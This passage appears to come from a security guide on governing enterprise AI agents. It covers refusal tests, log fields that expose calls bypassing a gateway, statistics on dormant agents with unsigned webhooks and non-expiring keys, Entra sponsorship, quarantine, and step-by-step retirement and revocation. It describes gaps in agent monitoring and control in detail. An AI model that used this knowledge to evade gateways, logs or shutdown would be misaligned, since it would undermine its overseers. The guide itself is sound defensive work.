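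The daily limit is a crude control on the risk that an agent's actions are harmful in combination, a problem nobody has solved well. An agent may have permission to read a sensitive file and to send email, and each action may look fine alone even though together they could leak the file. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that adds up what an agent has obtained and compares the total with what its task requires.

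*Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Microsoft is adding controls that grant access for each task and tighten it as an agent's risk rises. These could help with behaviour that no fixed rule covers. Surapani and colleagues caution that risk scores should not replace firm prohibitions. If the HR agent must never send salary data outside the company, a low risk score should not be grounds for an exception.

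### Refusal tests

A tester should begin each test with a permitted request that succeeds, then change only the condition being tested. Otherwise, the tester may mistake a failure caused by a mistyped address for a blocked route.

| Test | Result that proves the route is closed |
|---|---|
| Open the agent's demo website in a private browser window without logging in | The page shows no text from the agent, including a greeting |
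| Call Direct Line with the agent's ID and no secret, at least two hours after turning on secured access | Direct Line returns an error and no conversation opens |
| With "Require Microsoft authentication" on, call Direct Line with a valid secret but no user login | The error arrives before any content from the agent |
| Call the original endpoint without going through the gateway, using the old credential | The endpoint refuses, and the agent's log shows no new run |
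| Send the webhook a changed message, an old one, a repeat, and one from a sender not on the list | The receiver refuses all four, and the HR system shows no new booking |
| Call the tool server directly, without the agent and without a credential | The server refuses before it returns any data |
| Log in as an ordinary employee and ask for a colleague's salary | The HR system's log shows a refusal |

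The first six tests fail if the agent replies "I'm sorry, I can't help with that," because the request has reached the model and a differently worded one might succeed. In the last test, the employee is allowed to use the agent, so the HR system has to refuse the request.

The tester should repeat the tests after any change to the login settings, the gateway or the agent's endpoints.

### Log fields that reveal an unapproved route

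A log can show that somebody has used an unapproved route, but only if each entry records how the call arrived. These fields are the most useful:

| Field | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Agent ID and version | A draft or an old version is answering |
| Endpoint, channel or trigger | The call used a route that the approval does not list |
| ID of the caller's credential, without the secret | An unknown program or an old key made the call |
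| Signed-in user, or "none" | Someone used the agent without logging in |
| Source network address | An approved program's key is in use somewhere else |
| Gateway request ID | The call bypassed the gateway, if this is blank |
| Identity used for each tool | The agent is using its maker's login |
| Decision and the rule behind it | Someone is still trying an address that the company has closed |

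Every log entry also needs a timestamp. The company can then set an alert for any combination of agent, route and caller that it has not approved. Suppose the HR agent's log shows 500 runs in a day, and 12 lack a gateway request ID because they bypassed the gateway. If nine of those came from the old trial script and three from an unfamiliar address, the company should investigate the three first and block both callers from the endpoint.

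Surapani and colleagues also suggest recording the requested action, its details with sensitive parts removed, and any untrusted content that influenced it. They link each entry to the previous one with a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry, so that reviewers can detect if an entry has been deleted or changed.

The company should log changes to the settings as well. Datadog's ready-made rule *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio agent authentication modified* raises an alert when someone changes an agent so that it no longer requires a login. Copilot Studio has sometimes failed to record that change, so the company should also run the first refusal test on a schedule.

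The platform's log may be missing some runs, particularly anonymous ones. Comparing it with the HR system's own log can reveal them. If the HR system recorded a lookup by the agent's account at 3:12 a.m. and the platform's log has no run at that time, either the platform failed to log a run or someone used the agent's credential without running the agent.

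## Find and retire dormant and ownerless agents

Logs reveal nothing about an agent that nobody calls, so a company has to look for idle agents separately.

### How many agents sit idle

In October 2026 the security company Arrakis published a study of thousands of agents in its customers' production environments, covering 12 weeks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days. For a company with 1,000 enabled agents, the findings would look like this:

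| Finding | Share | Agents per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Had not run in 60 days | 76% | 760 |
| Had not run in 180 days | 44% | 440 |
| Had at least one unsecured trigger | 22.9% | 229 |
| Had keys or tokens in their settings that never expire | 19% | 190 |
| Were dormant, and an outsider could start them through an unsigned webhook | 24% of dormant agents | About 182 |

Pogorelec gives the share in the last row as "about a quarter". The more exact 24% comes from a Japanese news report, *AIエージェントの76％が60日以上未稼働、認証情報は有効なまま 休眠状態の24％は外部Webhookで起動可能* (三村, 2026). Multiplying it by 760 assumes that Arrakis counts an agent as dormant after 60 days. If Arrakis used 180 days for this finding, the number would be 0.24 × 440, or about 106.

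Arrakis's category of unsecured triggers includes unsigned webhooks and triggers that accept the same request twice or accept requests from addresses they should reject. If all the rows describe the same agents, at least 182 of the 229 agents with an unsecured trigger (about four in five) were dormant. Retiring dormant agents would then remove most of the agents with unsecured triggers without affecting any that had run in the past 60 days.

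These figures come from customers of one security company, Arrakis. Those customers may not resemble other companies, and a few with many agents could account for much of the total. Arrakis measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run, so an agent would look idle if its platform failed to log its runs. The headline of the press release, Hackread's *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), omits the 60-day period and doesn't mention that the agents belonged to Arrakis's customers.

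Arrakis measured exposure, not attacks, so the study doesn't show how often anyone misuses a dormant agent. But old access can keep working for years. In 2025, researchers logged in to the McHire test account, which had been unused since 2019.

Seventy percent of the agents had a connection that Arrakis classed as sensitive. That category includes cloud storage, but also marketing platforms and language model services, so a company cannot tell from the figure how many of its agents can open confidential files.

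### What each dormancy threshold gets wrong

A short threshold flags agents that are working normally on a slow schedule. Suppose an agent runs once every T days and a reviewer checks it on a random day, using a threshold of D days. If T is longer than D, the chance that the reviewer wrongly flags the agent is

(T − D) / T.

For a quarterly agent, T is about 91 days. With a 60-day threshold, the chance is (91 − 60) / 91, or 34%.

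| Threshold | Agents flagged per 1,000, from the Arrakis figures | Chance of flagging a quarterly agent | Chance of flagging a yearly agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | At least 760 | 67% | 92% |
| 60 days | 760 | 34% | 84% |
| 90 days | Between 440 and 760 | 1% | 75% |
| 180 days | 440 | None | 51% |

A long threshold leaves forgotten agents in place for longer. In the Arrakis figures, 320 agents per 1,000 (760 − 440) had last run between 60 and 180 days earlier. A company that waits 180 days would leave all of them in place for now, including any that an outsider can start.

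No single threshold works for every agent, because an agent that runs once a year looks dormant under all four. It helps to record how often each agent should run and flag it when it has been idle for one and a half times its longest normal gap, or about 138 days for a quarterly agent. For agents with no known schedule, 30 days is reasonable if they accept anonymous callers or hold powerful credentials, and 90 days is enough for the rest. A flag should normally lead to an email asking the owner about the agent, so a mistaken flag results only in an unnecessary email.

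A company should also apply the threshold to each route separately. Otherwise, if employees use the HR agent in Teams every day, it will never look dormant, even if its webhook last ran in March.

### Microsoft's 30-day searches and ServiceNow's 90-day list

Microsoft's ready-made searches use a 30-day cutoff for dormant published agents and ServiceNow's list uses 90 days, but they differ more importantly in what happens to the results.

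An analyst has to run or schedule Microsoft's searches and then decide what to do with the agents they find. One search covers drafts and measures the time since somebody last edited them, so it would return a draft that a forgotten script still calls every night.

ServiceNow automatically creates a task when an agent becomes dormant and assigns the task to the agent's owner, according to its *Security & privacy tab in AI Control Tower* (2025). It can also show dormant agents from Amazon Bedrock if the company has connected its AWS account.

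This works well for an agent that has an owner. If the owner left in June, a task assigned to them in September may go unread, so an administrator should look regularly for tasks that are unassigned or belong to disabled accounts. Some tasks will be false alarms. For example, an agent that runs on the first day of each quarter can pass the 90-day limit shortly before its next run, because a quarter can last 92 days.

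ServiceNow lets an administrator mute an agent if fixing its problem would be a risky change. Muting excludes the agent from the company's security score, so the score can improve even though the agent hasn't changed. Whoever mutes an agent should record the reason and a date to review it.

### How agents lose their owners

Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis, told Pogorelec's publication that when an agent falls out of use, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". His explanation is plausible, but Pogorelec gives no count of ownerless agents, so it is not a finding of the study.

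An agent can lose its owner when the person who made it resigns or moves to another department, or when a consultant who built it leaves at the end of a contract. It can also happen when a project team breaks up, even if all its members stay at the company, because each assumes that someone else is responsible for the agent. Other agents never had an owner, because a program created them or they came with purchased software.

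If an agent runs on its maker's credentials, it may stop working when the maker leaves and the IT department disables their account. The people who used it will soon complain, which identifies them. But if the agent logs in to a system that keeps its own accounts, and nobody closes the maker's account there, the agent can keep acting in the name of someone who no longer works for the company.

### Sponsors in Microsoft Entra

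Entra ID tries to prevent this by requiring a sponsor for each agent identity. A sponsor is a person or group responsible for deciding whether the agent is still needed. Microsoft separates this from the technical work of running the agent:

| Role | Required? | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Yes, when someone creates the identity | Disable or delete the identity, change its sponsors and request access for it |
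| Owner | No | Change settings and credentials, and disable, delete or restore the identity |
| Manager | No | Request access for the agent's user account, but not change or delete it |

The division makes sense because the person who knows whether HR still needs an agent often doesn't know how to change its credentials. A sponsor can switch the agent off without being able to reconfigure it.

Microsoft is inconsistent about whether a sponsor can switch the agent back on. It lists enabling an identity among a sponsor's powers in one passage, but says in another that only an owner can re-enable one. A company should test this before relying on a sponsor to reverse a mistaken shutdown.

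The sponsor requirement applies when someone creates the identity, but Microsoft says that companies should maintain sponsorship afterwards so that somebody takes over when a sponsor moves or leaves. If an employee creates an identity through an application and names no sponsor, that employee generally becomes the sponsor, so the agent loses both its maker and its sponsor when they resign.

A group can still sponsor an agent after one member leaves. Microsoft (2026) now requires new group sponsors to be Microsoft 365 groups or dynamic groups, whose membership follows a rule such as "everyone in the HR department". Existing group sponsors of other kinds remain valid. But in a group of 40 people, each may assume that someone else will deal with the agent, and a dynamic group may become empty if the company renames the department. A named person with a small group as backup is safer than either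 alone.

Some agents also have a user account in Entra, which can have its own sponsors. These sponsors can request access for the account but can't disable it. A reviewer who finds a sponsor on the account should check that the same person also sponsors the agent's identity, as Microsoft recommends.

Sponsors don't cover agents that have no Entra identity, such as older Copilot Studio agents and some agents on other platforms. For those, the company has to rely on the owner field in its own inventory. It can ask HR to include agents in the checklist for departing employees. It should also check for agents an employee owns when that person changes roles.

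### What Copilot Studio's quarantine stops

Quarantine is useful when nobody is sure whether an agent still matters, because an administrator can reverse it. Copilot Studio administrators quarantine agents through an API. Microsoft says users and makers can still see a quarantined agent, but nobody can interact with it. According to nBold's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Studio Agents*, makers can still edit the agent but cannot test it properly, and users who try it get an error message.

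| Part of the agent | During quarantine |
|---|---|
| Conversations with users | Stop |
| Name and settings | Stay visible to makers |
| Stored credentials and connections | Microsoft mentions no change, so assume they still work |
| Flows that call the agent | Microsoft mentions no change, so assume they still start |
| Keys and tokens that someone has copied | Still work until somebody revokes them |

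A flow that keeps running without its agent can cause confusion. Suppose an online form starts a flow that asks the HR agent to book leave and then emails the employee that the leave is booked. If the flow doesn't check whether the agent succeeded, employees will get confirmations for bookings that don't exist. Before quarantining an agent, an administrator should review the later steps of each flow that calls it.

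Quarantine also fails without warning on classic chatbots, the older kind of agent. The API reports success, but the chatbot remains available. After quarantining any agent, the administrator should therefore send it a message to check that it is unavailable.

Since June 2026, administrators have also been able to block Copilot Studio agents in the Microsoft 365 admin center, according to Collab365 Spaces' *Microsoft adds admin controls to block or delete custom Copilot agents* (2026). They can delete agents made in Agent Builder on the same screen, but not those made in Copilot Studio, which they can delete through Microsoft's Power Platform API. Transferring a Copilot Studio agent to a new owner requires specific roles or API calls. It would be worth checking whether a block stops calls through Direct Line as well as chats in Microsoft 365.

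### The retirement procedure

A Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 21% of organisations had a formal process for decommissioning agents, so most companies will have to write one. The steps should go from those that are easy to undo to those that are hard to undo:

| Step | What to do | Why at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notify | Give the owner, known callers and the owners of connected systems a date | Somebody can object before anything breaks |
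| 2. Quarantine | Make the agent unavailable | An administrator can reverse it if someone needs the agent |
| 3. Watch for failures | Check for complaints and for errors in the programs that call the agent | Calls still arrive and fail, which shows who depends on the agent |
| 4. Disable triggers | Turn off its webhooks, schedules and flows | Doing this sooner could have hidden some of the callers |
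| 5. Revoke credentials and grants | Cancel each one in the system that accepts it | Replacing a credential takes work, so it helps to know first that nobody needs it |
| 6. Remove the agent from other agents' tool lists | Search every agent that can delegate work | The agent's record still exists, which makes it easier to find the references |
| 7. Preserve logs | Save the run history, settings, approvals and a list of what was revoked | The saved copy includes the failures from step 3, and deletion may erase the originals |
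| 8. Delete | Delete the agent, its identity and any user account made for it | Nothing should depend on it by now |
| 9. Test | Try every old route and credential | Any earlier step may have missed something |

For example, an employee copies the HR agent in March and abandons the copy on resigning in June. In September an administrator finds the copy and can't notify its maker, so she writes to the head of HR and the owner of the HR system. She quarantines the copy a week later. Over the next two weeks, a branch office's old online form fails three times. The staff there never heard about the new form, so she points them to the approved one, then turns off the copy's webhook and continues with the remaining steps.

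If she had deleted the copy on the first day, the branch office would still have complained eventually, but nobody could have restored the agent while they sorted out the problem.

The watch in step 3 should last at least as long as the longest gap between expected runs. For a quarterly job, this would leave the agent's credentials in place for three months, so it is better to ask the job's owner to run it early with harmless data. If the owner is unknown, the company can revoke the most powerful credentials after two weeks and keep the quarantined agent and its settings until the quarter ends.

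Logs may expire before step 7. If the platform keeps run history for only 30 days, someone should export it at the start and again before deletion.

Microsoft recommends keeping a list of agents due for retirement. ServiceNow's *Combined AI Control Tower release notes for upgrades from Xanadu to Australia* describes formal offboarding requests for agents, models, datasets and MCP servers. An agent may still be running after its offboarding request is completed. The governance product Rencore includes a check for ServiceNow agents that remain active after a reviewer has rejected them, which suggests that an agent's records can differ from its actual state.

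### Revoke access in every connected system

Each system decides for itself whether to accept a credential, so cancelling one in the HR system has no effect on the calendar. Suppose the abandoned copy has three credentials:

| Credential | Where to revoke it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| API key for the HR system | The HR system | The approved HR agent uses the same key and would stop working |
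| OAuth grant for the staff calendar | The calendar's list of grants | An access token that the calendar has already issued may work until it expires |
| API key for an outside translation service | The vendor's website | The account may be in the former employee's name |

Disabling the copy's identity in Entra would not cancel either API key, because the HR system and the translation service check those keys without using Entra. The same problem affects the 19% of agents in the Arrakis study with embedded keys that never expire, since those keys can keep working after the agent is retired.

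Copying an agent can also copy a key written into its settings. The administrator therefore has to give the approved HR agent a new key and confirm that it works before she revokes the old one. From then on, each agent should have its own key.

Access can also pass through other agents. If the abandoned copy could request salary figures from a payroll agent, revoking the copy's credentials would not remove the payroll agent's access. The administrator also has to remove the copy from the payroll agent's list of accepted callers and check whether the payroll agent lists the copy as one of its tools.

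To find all this, she can start by comparing the stored credentials in the inventory with the sign-in logs of the connected systems. If a system has recorded logins by the agent but does not appear in the inventory, the agent's access to that system needs to be revoked too.

### When switching off an agent does more harm

An agent that nobody has called for 80 days may still be needed to prepare a tax return due next week. If it fails on deadline day, the company may have to pay a penalty, and the person who could rebuild the agent may have left. It is better to find a new owner for such an agent and narrow its access first. The company can restrict the webhook to one caller, replace the maker's login with a limited account, and leave the agent running until the return is filed.

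An administrator can also disable more agents than intended. In Entra, a blueprint is a template from which a company creates agent identities. Semperis explains that disabling a blueprint disables every identity made from it. If a blueprint has 12 identities and three belong to dormant agents, disabling the blueprint would interrupt nine working agents. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, the admin center shows which identities come from each blueprint, so the administrator can check first and disable the three individually.

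### When to act at once

Some situations are too dangerous for a week's notice. The company should act immediately if:

- an unknown caller has started the agent
- someone has found one of its credentials in a public place or in stolen data
- a vendor that holds its tokens has reported a breach
- anyone can call it without logging in and it can read confidential records, move money or change access rights.

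In the first three cases, an intruder may already hold a working credential, which quarantine does not cancel. The company should revoke credentials and quarantine the agent at the same time, save the logs, and notify people afterwards. In the fourth case, there may be no intruder yet, so quarantining the agent and closing its open route is usually enough for the first hour. The rest of the procedure can then follow in its normal order.

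Under this rule, the company should quarantine many of the dormant agents that were open to outside requests (roughly 182 of every 1,000 agents) on the day it finds them. This may occasionally interrupt a quarterly job, which is acceptable when an administrator can undo the quarantine.

ServiceNow has added an emergency "kill switch". According to the company, it can deactivate and reinstate agents on ServiceNow's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and AgentCore, with limited support for Google's Vertex AI. It can also revoke an agent's session tokens through Okta. ServiceNow does not mention API keys issued by other systems, so someone still has to cancel those one at a time.

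That work can be slow. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* reports that organisations estimated an average of 14 hours to detect a compromised agent and nearly a week to contain and repair the damage. More than six in ten had already revoked or replaced an agent's credentials because they suspected exposure. Since these times are estimates, a company can get a better figure by extending its revocation rehearsals to a harmless agent with credentials in several systems.

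### Test that the agent is gone

The administrator needs the old credentials to test whether they still work. She should keep them in the company's password vault until the tests are over and then destroy them.

She first calls the abandoned copy's webhook, API endpoint and test link. Each should return an error. Then she tries each credential, including the calendar refresh token, directly in the system that used to accept it. Finally, she gives the payroll agent a harmless task that it once passed to the copy. The payroll agent should finish the task another way or report that it can't, and its log should contain no attempt to call the copy.

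If a route still responds, the administrator may have deleted the wrong agent, because the copy had the same name as the original. She should check the identifier before doing anything else. If only a credential still works, the agent may be gone, but its access path is still open and she has to go back to step 5.

The tests are worth repeating a month later. An owner can restore a deleted Entra identity until someone permanently deletes it, and a monthly job may contain a key that nobody found the first time.

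The inventory should keep a row for the retired agent, with its identifier, the date of deletion and the test results. The company can then set an alert for that identifier. If it appears in the logs again, someone has restored the agent or the company missed a route when retiring it.
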